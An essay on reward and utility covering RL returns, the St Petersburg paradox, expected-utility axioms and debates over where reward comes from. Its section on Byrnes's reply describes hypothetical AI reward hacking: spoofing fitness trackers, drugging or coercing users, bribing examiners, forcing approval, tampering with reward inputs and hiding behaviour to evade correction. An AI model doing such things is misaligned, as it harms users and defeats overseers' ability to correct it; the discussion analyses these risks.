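# Reward and Utility: Why the Worth of a Reward Depends on Who Receives It

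## What reward and utility mean

Reward and utility are numbers that measure how well things go for an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Reward is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring it high numbers. Utility is used in economics and in decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results. In each field, the best action is the one with the highest expected total. But reinforcement learning takes the number as given and derives behaviour from it, while modern decision theory takes a person's preferences as given and derives the number from them.

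### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, changes in response, and the agent then receives a new observation and a single number, the reward. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. In supervised learning, a machine learns from examples labelled with correct answers, but a reinforcement learner isn't told which move is right. It has to find good moves by trying them, and the reward for a good move may come forty moves later.

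Because of that delay the agent aims at the return, the sum of its rewards over time, and it usually counts later rewards for less. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, the return from step t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends: a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. It also favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Another way to read γ is as a guess about survival, since the agent behaves as if each step carried a probability of 1 − γ that everything stops.

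Suppose a delivery robot climbs a ramp, crosses a landing and hands over a parcel, with rewards of −1, 0 and 10 for the three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from the bottom of the ramp is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Many algorithms get the same answer by working backwards. The last step is worth 10, so the landing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the bottom of the ramp is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1.

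If the customer is home only six times in ten, and the robot gets 0 at the door otherwise, the expected reward for the last step falls to 6, the landing is worth 5.4, and the start is worth 3.86. The last two figures come from a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from each situation onward if it keeps to its policy, its rule for choosing actions. Crossing the landing brings a reward of 0, but the landing has a value of 5.4 because of what usually comes next. A good agent chooses actions by value and accepts low rewards along the way.

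The robot might also be able to leave the parcel in a ground-floor locker, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the job immediately. At γ = 0.9, the ramp is better, since it is worth 3.86. At γ = 0.5, the ramp is worth only −1 + 0.25 × 6 = 0.5, so the locker is better. Only the discount differs between the two cases, so a list of rewards doesn't determine what an agent is trying to achieve unless the discount is also specified.

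Textbooks usually draw the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. Murphy's survey opens with a diagram in which the agent computes its reward internally, by comparing its own state with its goal. A few pages later, it introduces the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, in which the environment sends the reward to the agent, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The return and the value function are the same either way, which is probably why few people worry about where the reward is computed. The difference matters a good deal when we ask what a reward is worth to a particular agent.

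### The St Petersburg game

Utility has a longer history. Early eighteenth-century mathematicians valued a gamble by its expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli found a gamble for which this method fails badly. His version used a die. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Gabriel Cramer of Geneva replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Cramer's version became the standard one.

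Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if the first heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible ending adds half a ducat to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Paul wins no more than 2 ducats three times in four, and any sensible person in his place would gladly sell the chance for 20.

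Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic answer in a Latin paper of 1738, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He thought the fault in valuing a gamble by its expected value was that this ignored the person's circumstances. Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli did not think the man foolish to sell it for 9,000, but he thought a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. So people cannot all use the same rule to value the ticket. He wrote that an item's price is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person valuing it.

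His remedy was to keep the averaging and change what goes into it. Instead of averaging the ducats, average their utility, and then find the sure gain that has the same utility as that average. Economists now call this sure amount the certainty equivalent of the gamble. For the utility itself he proposed that a small gain dx adds an amount proportional to dx and inversely proportional to the wealth x that the person already has:

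dy = b dx/x, and therefore y = b log x + constant.

Each additional ducat then adds less utility than the one before it, which is called diminishing marginal utility. Going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

Under this rule, the value of a coin toss for 100 or nothing depends on how much a person already owns. Someone who owns 100 will end up with either 100 or 200. The natural logarithms of these are 4.605 and 5.298, their average is 4.952, and the amount whose logarithm is 4.952 is about 141.4, so the toss is worth about 41.4 to this person. Taking the square root of 100 × 200 gives the same amount more quickly. For someone who owns 10,000, the square root of 10,000 × 10,100 is about 10,049.9, so the toss is worth about 49.9, almost the full expected value of 50. To someone who owns only 10, it is worth about 23.

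The same rule gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. Bernoulli calculated that the game is worth 2 ducats to a player who owns nothing, about 3 to one who owns ten ducats, about 4 to one who owns a hundred and about 6 to one who owns a thousand. Cramer had reached a similar answer ten years earlier. He assumed that satisfaction grows with the square root of money, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats.

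The paper also considers a more practical case, marine insurance. A Petersburg merchant has goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles at home. Five in a hundred ships sink on the route at that season, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. By the logarithmic rule, he should buy it only if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should have at least 14,243 rubles before taking on the risk. A merchant of small means and a wealthy insurer can therefore agree on the odds and the price and both be better off, which would be impossible if the risk had the same worth for everyone.

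Bernoulli knew that the utility of a gain depends on more than wealth. He imagined a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. This man may well value that gain more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli also remarked that one ducat means more to some people than many ducats do to others who are less rich but more generous, but he set such differences of character aside. He called cases like the prisoner's exceedingly rare, which seems hasty because debts, deadlines and entrance fees put many people in a similar position. The logarithm is a reasonable guess about typical people and typical gains, but the argument doesn't prove that anyone's utility must take that form.

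Nicolaus had a different reservation. He accepted the rule for a man weighing his own prospects, but thought a third person who has to value another's prospects fairly, such as a judge, was in a different position. The old rule, which ignores who the players are, has some appeal for a judge.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes revive the puzzle. If the prize for a first heads on toss n is worth 2ⁿ units of the player's own utility, each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is again infinite, however fast the marginal utility of money falls. For a player with logarithmic utility, the prizes must grow extremely fast, bringing total wealth to e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, but the formula allows them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow avoided the problem by requiring that utility have an upper limit.

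### From preferences to numbers

Bernoulli wrote down a formula for utility and derived choices from it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead with a preference relation, which is one person's ranking of lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, so a sure thing is a lottery with one entry. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they took the probabilities to be objective chances, like those of a fair coin. Other theorists use the person's own degrees of belief.

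They then laid down conditions, or axioms, that a sensible ranking should meet. In the grouping used by Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, which restates the theory in the proof-checking language Lean, these come to four principles:

- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity. Someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
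- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence. If A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise. It makes no difference what C is.

The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it can go broke. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and the swaps never end. Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Even death does not seem to be such an outcome, since people cross busy roads to save a dollar. Independence is the most disputed of the four, because people often violate it in experiments. According to *Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers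 also doubt completeness, because they think rationality does not require anyone to have a view on every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps without becoming inconsistent.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of p(x)u(x) over the outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x.

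The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose the possible outcomes are a concert ticket, a book and nothing, and Anna ranks them in that order. We give the ticket a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. We offer her a choice between the book for certain and a gamble that gives her the ticket with probability p and otherwise nothing, and we vary p until she has no preference. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If p is 0.6, the book has a utility of 0.6. Independence lets us replace the book in any lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the ticket. Every lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of the ticket, and Anna prefers the lottery with the higher chance. For example, she would choose the book over a fair coin toss for the ticket, because the book has a utility of 0.6 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5.

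The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply Anna's numbers by 10 and add 20, her utilities become 20 for nothing, 26 for the book and 30 for the ticket. The coin toss is now worth 25, so she still takes the book. We can choose any zero and any positive unit, just as we can record the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Other changes do not preserve her choices. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three prizes in order but lowers the book to 0.36, below the coin toss at 0.5, so the squared numbers no longer represent her preferences. Anna's choices fix the ratios between differences in utility, so the step from nothing to the book is 60 per cent of the step from nothing to the ticket on every scale that represents them. They do not determine how her scale compares with another person's, so if Ben's utility for the ticket is 50, he does not necessarily want it more than she does.

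Reward is less flexible than this. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the delivery robot's behaviour, but adding a constant to each one may. Subtracting 5 from each reward lowers the value of the ramp, which takes three steps, from 3.86 to −9.69, and that of the locker, which takes one, from 2 to −3, so the robot switches to the locker. A utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense attaches to a whole outcome, and its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the return of a whole run. Adding the same constant to every run's return changes no choices, but adding a constant at every step favours or penalises long runs, depending on its sign.

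Von Neumann and Morgenstern said they had more or less defined utility as the quantity for which it is legitimate to take expectations. The theorem does not require Anna to have any such number in mind, or to get 0.6 units of anything from reading the book.

### Outcomes, feelings and numbers

People use "reward" and "utility" for at least three things: the physical outcome, such as a monkey getting juice or a gambler getting 100 ducats; the pleasure that follows; and the number that guides choice or learning. A biologist may call the juice a reward, a runner may say that finishing was its own reward and mean the feeling, and an engineer means the number that the program learns from. The meaning of "utility" has also changed. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made utility the basis of morals in 1789, used the word to refer to pleasure and pain, while most economists today use it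 for a number inferred from choices. Keeping "reward" for the learner's number and calling the juice and the ducats outcomes avoids a lot of confusion.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two senses of utility separate names. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain itself. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

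Kahneman and colleagues report much the same gap in people with ordinary memories. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy in a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of their ratings at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted the later judgement fairly well (a correlation of 0.67). The length of the procedure varied a great deal around a mean of 23 minutes, but it was almost uncorrelated with the later judgement (0.03). These are only correlations, but a further study tested the effect experimentally with 682 patients. For a random half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over, which was uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what came just before. The extra minute added to these patients' total discomfort, yet they remembered the procedure as less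 bad than the other patients did.

Such memories affect later decisions. When choosing which episode to repeat, people generally pick the one they remember as better, even if their own moment-by-moment ratings show that it was more painful. An economist who inferred utilities from these choices would get numbers that fit the choices but don't accurately measure the pain. Neither quantity is wrong. Kahneman and colleagues claim only that pleasure is a relevant measure of how things went in some situations, such as medical care, not that it is all that matters.

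Engineers use "reward" in yet another sense. A chess program can receive a reward of +1 without feeling anything, and no one has to infer that reward from the program's choices, because engineers set it before the program learns to make any.

### Whose number is it?

Murphy describes maximising expected reward as an instance of maximising expected utility. As mathematics this is right, with the return standing in for utility. But it leaves open where the reward function comes from. In decision theory the utilities belong to somebody: they are Anna's, and they summarise her preferences. In the usual drawing of reinforcement learning the number arrives from outside, and in that respect it looks more like Bernoulli's price, which is the same for everyone, than like his utility. Does the world fix what an outcome is worth to an agent, or does the worth depend on the agent? And if a reward function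 is a kind of utility function, whose is it? There are four main answers:

- Reward comes from the environment. It defines the agent's task, and on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis any goal at all amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal.
- The agent makes its own reward. The world supplies only events, and some process inside the agent, which in animals is a product of evolution, turns them into numbers.
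- Reward writes down someone's preferences, whether the agent's own or those of its designer, and theorems in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern give the conditions under which this is possible.
- Reward trains an agent without being what it values. It is a cause of the agent's habits and aims, and the aims that come out of training may have little to do with reward.

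## The view that reward comes from the environment

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, did much to make it standard to draw reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. In the first chapter, they write that the environment sends the agent its reward at each step (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Taken literally, this is odd, because a rat's own brain produces its reward signal, and a robot's usually comes from a few lines of code running on its own computer. In the third chapter, they acknowledge that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they count the computation as external to the agent anyway.

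### Where the agent ends

Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The agent is therefore only the part that chooses, and its boundary lies inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors are part of its environment, and a person's muscles and skeleton are part of theirs. Deciding to lift an arm doesn't guarantee that it will move, because it may be tired or stuck under a shelf.

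Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a reinforcement learning agent as the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and warns against thinking of it as the whole animal or robot. A second component, which he calls the critic, turns situations into rewards. The critic is part of the agent's environment even though it is inside the animal's nervous system.

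The reward computation sits outside the agent because it defines the task. If the delivery robot could set its own reward to 10 at every step, it would get the highest possible return by standing in the hallway with the parcel, and it would have nothing left to learn. The rule limits only the agent's control over its reward. An agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

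The boundary between agent and environment can also move. A program that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot is an agent, and the rest of the robot is part of its environment. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto ask whether the driver's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, twitches of muscle, or choices of where to go. They also ask whether there's any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether it's a free choice. In the main text they say that, in practice, we fix the boundary when we select the states, actions and rewards of the task that interests us.

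The claim that reward comes from the environment is true largely by definition. Sutton and Barto drew the boundary between agent and environment so that the source of reward would fall on the environment's side, rather than discovering that worth exists there.

### What the convention buys

Defining reward as something that comes from the environment has been useful. It suits board games, where the rules settle who has won. Researchers used to treat openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had a single objective, with a reward of 0 until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaZero learned all of those skills together and found new opening sequences. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative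 of chess. A learner that takes its reward as given can move to another game without anyone redesigning how it learns.

Barto says the theory as a whole needs only some bounded function from situations to numbers, and it doesn't matter where the function came from. He acknowledges that this sidesteps utility theory and much of what psychologists mean by motivation. He considers that an advantage because it let researchers make progress on learning before anyone had worked out how rewards arise in each case.

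A fixed external reward also makes scores comparable. If one chess program's reward counts wins and another's counts captured pieces, comparing their totals is meaningless. If both are rewarded for the result under the rules of chess, 60 wins in 100 games means the same thing for each, and neither can improve its record by counting captures instead.

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They think designers should use the reward to convey what they want and let the agent learn how to achieve it.

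### Who picks the numbers?

Even in a board game, where the rules determine whether a game ended in a draw, someone still has to decide what numerical reward a draw gets. In chess, a draw usually gets 0, halfway between a win and a loss. In a tic-tac-toe example, Sutton and Barto treat draws and losses as equally bad.

The choice of reward values can change how an agent should play, even when the rules of the game stay the same. Suppose a chess player can take a guaranteed draw or play on, with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. If a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, playing on has an expected reward of −0.2, so the draw is better. If a win is +1 and a draw and a loss are both 0, playing on has an expected reward of 0.4, so playing on is better. A player who needs a win in the last round to take the tournament has good reason to use the second set of values.

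Sometimes the choice of reward makes little difference. To train a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, a designer can give +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or −1 when it falls together with a discount on later rewards. Either way, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. Other rewards fail to produce the intended behavior. In another exercise, Sutton and Barto imagine a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and whose performance doesn't improve. The return is 1 whether the robot escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so it gains nothing by escaping faster. A reward of −1 per step fixes this by giving faster escapes a higher return.

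A more realistic case is a simulated glider that Reddy, Celani and colleagues trained to soar on rising air, in work that Sutton and Barto describe. The aim was to gain altitude, so the researchers first based the reward on the altitude gained by the end of each flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider failed to learn from this in flights of realistic length. After trying several alternatives, they found that learning went best when the reward at each second combined the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration. The simulation supplied the altitude, wind speed and acceleration, but the researchers decided which of them counted towards the reward.

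Sutton and Barto account for such decisions by saying that designing a reward means designing part of the agent's environment. This is consistent, but "environment" then includes the engineer's code and, indirectly, the engineer's judgement about what to encourage.

### Any goal, and any ability

Sutton put forward his reward hypothesis in 2004. In the textbook's version, we can usefully describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of "a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. In the textbook's examples, a robot learning to walk gets a reward proportional to its forward motion, and one that collects empty cans gets +1 for each can and perhaps a negative reward when somebody yells at it. The hypothesis applies to every goal, not just simple ones like these. Whether it holds is partly a mathematical question, which Abel, Precup and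 colleagues (2021) began to study systematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

The word "received" fits the view that reward comes from outside, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on that view. The hypothesis is that each goal has some suitable stream of numbers, which someone who thinks agents make their own rewards could also accept.

Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, go further and propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express goals, because their claim is about what an agent develops while pursuing a single goal. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Nobody has to reward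 it for memory or deception. This makes the claim interesting, since it would be trivial to say that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it.

According to this hypothesis, the choice of reward hardly matters for intelligence if the world is complicated enough. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or build a corporation. Their evidence comes from AlphaZero and similar programs, and they admit that the settings of these programs are far narrower than the natural world. They also don't guarantee how quickly such abilities would appear.

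If the hypothesis is right, it explains how an agent might become capable, but it doesn't help us choose what the agent should pursue. The head of the pebble corporation could be brilliant and would still rank every outcome by the number of round pebbles in it. If almost any reward leads to intelligence, an agent's intelligence isn't evidence that it was given the right reward.

### Grounded rewards

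Outside games, finding a good reward is much harder. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest where one might come from. They criticise training language models on the judgements of human raters. For example, an expert might score a model's health advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They think this limits what a model can learn, because raters will mark down good strategies they don't appreciate.

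Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards instead, which depend on what happens after the agent acts. The source can still be a person. An expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded signal. Other signals come from instruments and records, and their long list includes profit, exam results, energy consumption, likes, hunger, and pleasure and pain. Their most impressive example of learning from experience is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The reward there is nearly as clear-cut as in a board game, since a proof either passes the system's check or doesn't.

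Most things people want from an assistant aren't like that, and no single measurement would serve everyone. So Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, and output a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or on the result of a Spanish exam if the user asks for help with Spanish.

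Learning would then happen at two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises whatever mix of measurements the network currently uses. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the mix. A small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of learning. Silver and Sutton hope that this feedback would also catch mistakes. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward function before that happened, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

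### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably be built on reinforcement learning. But he thinks they haven't answered the question of what code would make such a system try to do a particular thing.

He takes their examples one at a time. If the reward depends on the steps that a wearable tracker records, the AI can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on heart rate and sleep, the AI can force the user to exercise forever, or drug them. It can bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. And if the reward includes the user's feedback, the AI can force the user to give good feedback.

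He thinks the second level doesn't help. He imagines a hundred measured quantities, with the user's feedback setting the weight on each. If every possible set of weights leads a sufficiently capable AI to do something terrible, the feedback only determines which terrible thing it does.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". Byrnes supports it with examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, which is a good challenge, but not a proof. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists. His worst cases also require an AI with far more freedom than a fitness app has, but milder versions have already happened. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a program learned to score points by driving in circles instead of following the course.

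With today's systems, designers notice such behaviour, change the reward and train again. Silver and Sutton rely on essentially the same remedy when they write that trial and error can often correct a bad reward function over time. Byrnes agrees that this works for now, but he expects it to fail once an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because the AI would then plan around it and might hide what it was doing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice the problem while they can still fix it, and Silver and Sutton give little reason to expect that people will.

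Byrnes seems clearly right on the narrower charge that the choice of reward function remains open. Silver and Sutton describe a mechanism for choosing rewards and give two examples of what it might choose, but the only standard they give for comparing choices is the user's satisfaction. They do present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach, though, and Byrnes quotes Silver saying on a podcast that an enormous amount of research remains.

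The paint shaker also shows a weakness in the boundary rule. A Go program can only place stones, so it can't change what counts as a win. The fitness assistant may be equally unable to rewrite its reward formula, but it can interfere with the tracker that feeds the formula. If it also had money, tools and the ability to run code, it might be able to change the formula itself. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent can change at will is no longer part of its environment. Engineers can assume that the reward is out of the agent's reach in a board game, but they have to make sure of it when the agent acts in the wider world.

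### Does the environment supply the mix?

Formally, reward does come from the environment, because the user, the tracker and the neural network are all outside the part that chooses actions. Silver and colleagues already allowed for this in 2021, when they wrote that a person in the environment could determine the reward through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a remark. The mathematics of the learning loop does not have to change.

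But the formal answer doesn't show that the world determines what an outcome is worth. Suppose an assistant persuades two users to give up an evening walk and go to bed earlier. Each gets one more hour of sleep and takes 2,000 fewer steps. The first user sleeps badly, so the weights are 1 for each extra hour of sleep and 0.2 for each extra thousand steps, and the reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The second is training for a long hike, so the weights are reversed and the reward is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8. The measurements are identical, but the assistant should repeat its advice to the first user and drop it for the second. The hours and steps, like Bernoulli's price, are the same for everyone, while the weights, like his utility, depend on whose goal it is.

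Silver and Sutton come close to saying this in a footnote. They suggest that one may also treat the user's feedback as the single overall reward, and the mix of measurements as an "intrinsic" reward function that the system constructs to get good feedback. On that reading, the environment supplies only the user's reaction, and the system works out for itself what an hour's sleep is worth. Byrnes doubts that this is quite the same proposal, and objects that an AI could still get more reward by forcing the user to approve.

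In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for modelling environments in detail while neglecting agents, a habit they call the environment spotlight. With the user-guided reward, for example, describing the weights as part of the environment makes it easy to forget that they came from one person's wish to sleep better. Some of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list, such as hunger and pain, already depend on the state of a particular body, so the same slice of cake can leave one person hungry and another uncomfortably full.

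## The view that the agent makes its own reward

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg thinks the reward arrow is in the wrong place. In the essay *Computer-science Reinforcement Learning got Rewards Wrong*, Goldberg argues that the world only changes state, and the agent turns what it observes of the change into a reward. Two agents can therefore observe the same change and get different rewards. On this account, nobody has to explain how hunger gets into the environment, because hunger is part of how a particular agent produces its reward.

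The formal change is small. In Goldberg's version, the environment returns only the new state, or the part of it the agent can observe, and each agent applies its own reward function.

### One game, three players

Goldberg's example is a video game. One player wants to finish fast, another wants to shoot no monsters, and a third wants to see every screen. Suppose a level has 20 screens and we have recordings of two playthroughs that both reach the exit. In the first, the player takes 6 minutes, visits 8 screens and kills 9 monsters. In the second, the player takes 15 minutes, visits all 20 screens and kills 2 monsters.

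Now let each player score both recordings as if they were their own, with no discounting:

| Player | Reward function | First playthrough | Second playthrough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | −1 for each minute | −6 | −15 |
| Peaceful | −1 for each monster shot | −9 | −2 |
| Explorer | +1 for each screen on the first visit | 8 | 20 |

The fast player ranks the first playthrough higher, and the other two players rank the second higher. The game did exactly the same things in every row, and nothing in the level itself makes 6 minutes and 9 dead monsters better or worse than 15 minutes and 2 dead monsters.

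The peaceful player and the explorer agree here only by coincidence. Suppose they reach a fork near the exit. A corridor takes one minute and leads through a screen they haven't seen, but they would have to shoot three monsters. A detour takes four minutes through empty screens they already know. The explorer gets 1 for the corridor and 0 for the detour, so the explorer takes the corridor. The fast player does too, because it gives −1 instead of −4. The peaceful player gets −3 for the corridor and 0 for the detour, and takes the detour.

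The explorer's reward also depends on memory. The explorer gets a reward of 1 on the first visit to a screen and 0 on the second, even if the game shows the same picture both times. To send this reward, the game would have to record what this player had already seen. Many games display a score, but if the world only changes state, the score is just part of what the screen shows. The peaceful player still gets a reward of −1 for shooting a monster, even if the score goes up by 100 points.

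The example doesn't explain how the players got their reward functions. A person who likes exploring probably didn't choose to like it, and a program that explores does so because a programmer wrote the rule. Goldberg's claim is about where the number arises, and it is compatible with several explanations of what shaped the rule.

### The critic in the animal's head

Barto and several colleagues had already redrawn the diagram in much this way, with animals in mind. In 2004, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, split the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except the part that makes decisions, and it contains the critic. The critic combines sensations from outside with memories and the state of the body, such as blood sugar and temperature, and passes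 a reward to the decision-maker. The decision-maker sends its decisions to the internal environment, where the muscles turn them into actions.

In the redrawn diagram, a pat on the head is only an external stimulus, which the internal environment converts into an amount of reward. The same is true of food, money and praise, so Barto and Şimşek conclude in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that "all reward is intrinsic" in this model.

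Psychologists separate extrinsic motivation, such as working for a prize, from intrinsic motivation, such as doing a puzzle because it is enjoyable. On this view, the difference can't be that one reward comes from outside and the other from inside. Barto and Şimşek suggest that an extrinsic reward function suits one particular problem, while an intrinsic one helps an agent learn to solve many. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in the later of the two papers titled *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, think there is no sharp line. Evolution could have made eating and playing rewarding for the same reason, that both help an animal to reproduce, though eating does so more directly.

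Barto and his colleagues still use "agent" for the decision-maker alone, as the textbook does, while Goldberg uses it for something more like the whole animal. Despite this difference in vocabulary, they agree on a good deal. Both hold that the pat on the head has no numerical value until something inside the organism assigns it one, and that another organism, or the same one in another mood, could assign it a different value.

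### Is it only notation?

An obvious objection is that moving the reward function into the agent changes nothing of substance, because the returns stay the same. The fast player gets −15 for the second playthrough either way. The people who redrew the diagram agree. Barto and Şimşek describe their version as adding structure to the old one without changing it, and Singh and colleagues write that their refinements "do not materially change the RL framework".

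The complaint is right for one agent with one fixed reward function, but it gets weaker when there are several agents. A standard environment includes its reward function, so three players in ten levels make thirty environments, while Goldberg's version has ten levels and three reward functions. If the explorer has mapped a level and then decides to race through it, the map is still good. But the standard model treats this as a new environment, and an engineer who took that literally might make the program relearn the level from scratch.

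Where we draw the line between agent and environment can also affect the theory. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that process their input before learning from it, a step that engineers can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Suppose a program turns colour pictures grey, and two rooms differ only in the colour of their doors. The red door leads to a return of 10 and the blue door to 0. If the conversion to grey is part of the agent, the environment has two states, worth 10 and 0. If it is part of the environment, the rooms become a single state, worth 5 if they are equally common. The program and its behaviour are the same in both descriptions, but Jiang points out that a mathematical guarantee of good performance may differ between them. He proposes an analysis that gives the same result wherever we draw the line.

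Jiang's remedy partly supports the sceptic, because it treats the two descriptions as equivalent and tries to make the choice between them harmless. But notation that can mislead theorists about their own guarantees can also mislead them about worth. If reward is part of the level, it is natural to ask how much a screen is worth, but if reward is part of the player, we also have to specify which player we mean.

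### A less general agent

AlphaZero could move from Go to chess partly because it took its reward as given. An agent with a built-in reward function can't switch games so easily. The peaceful player brings a dislike of shooting to every game, including games that are entirely about shooting. Goldberg's change therefore makes the agent less general, which Goldberg counts as a gain.

That seems reasonable once we separate the agent from its method of learning. All three players could run the same learning algorithm and differ in one short function, so the algorithm is as general as before. The agent has become more particular, just as any one person has narrower tastes than humanity does. A built-in reward function can also be useful across many tasks. Singh, Barto and Chentanez argued that engineers shouldn't have to design a new motivational system for each problem, since animals manage with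 one.

They tested the idea in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one of which turned music on and the other off. The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. To make it cry out, the agent had to switch the light on to tell the blocks apart, start the music, switch the light off and kick the ball into the bell, which took 14 steps in all.

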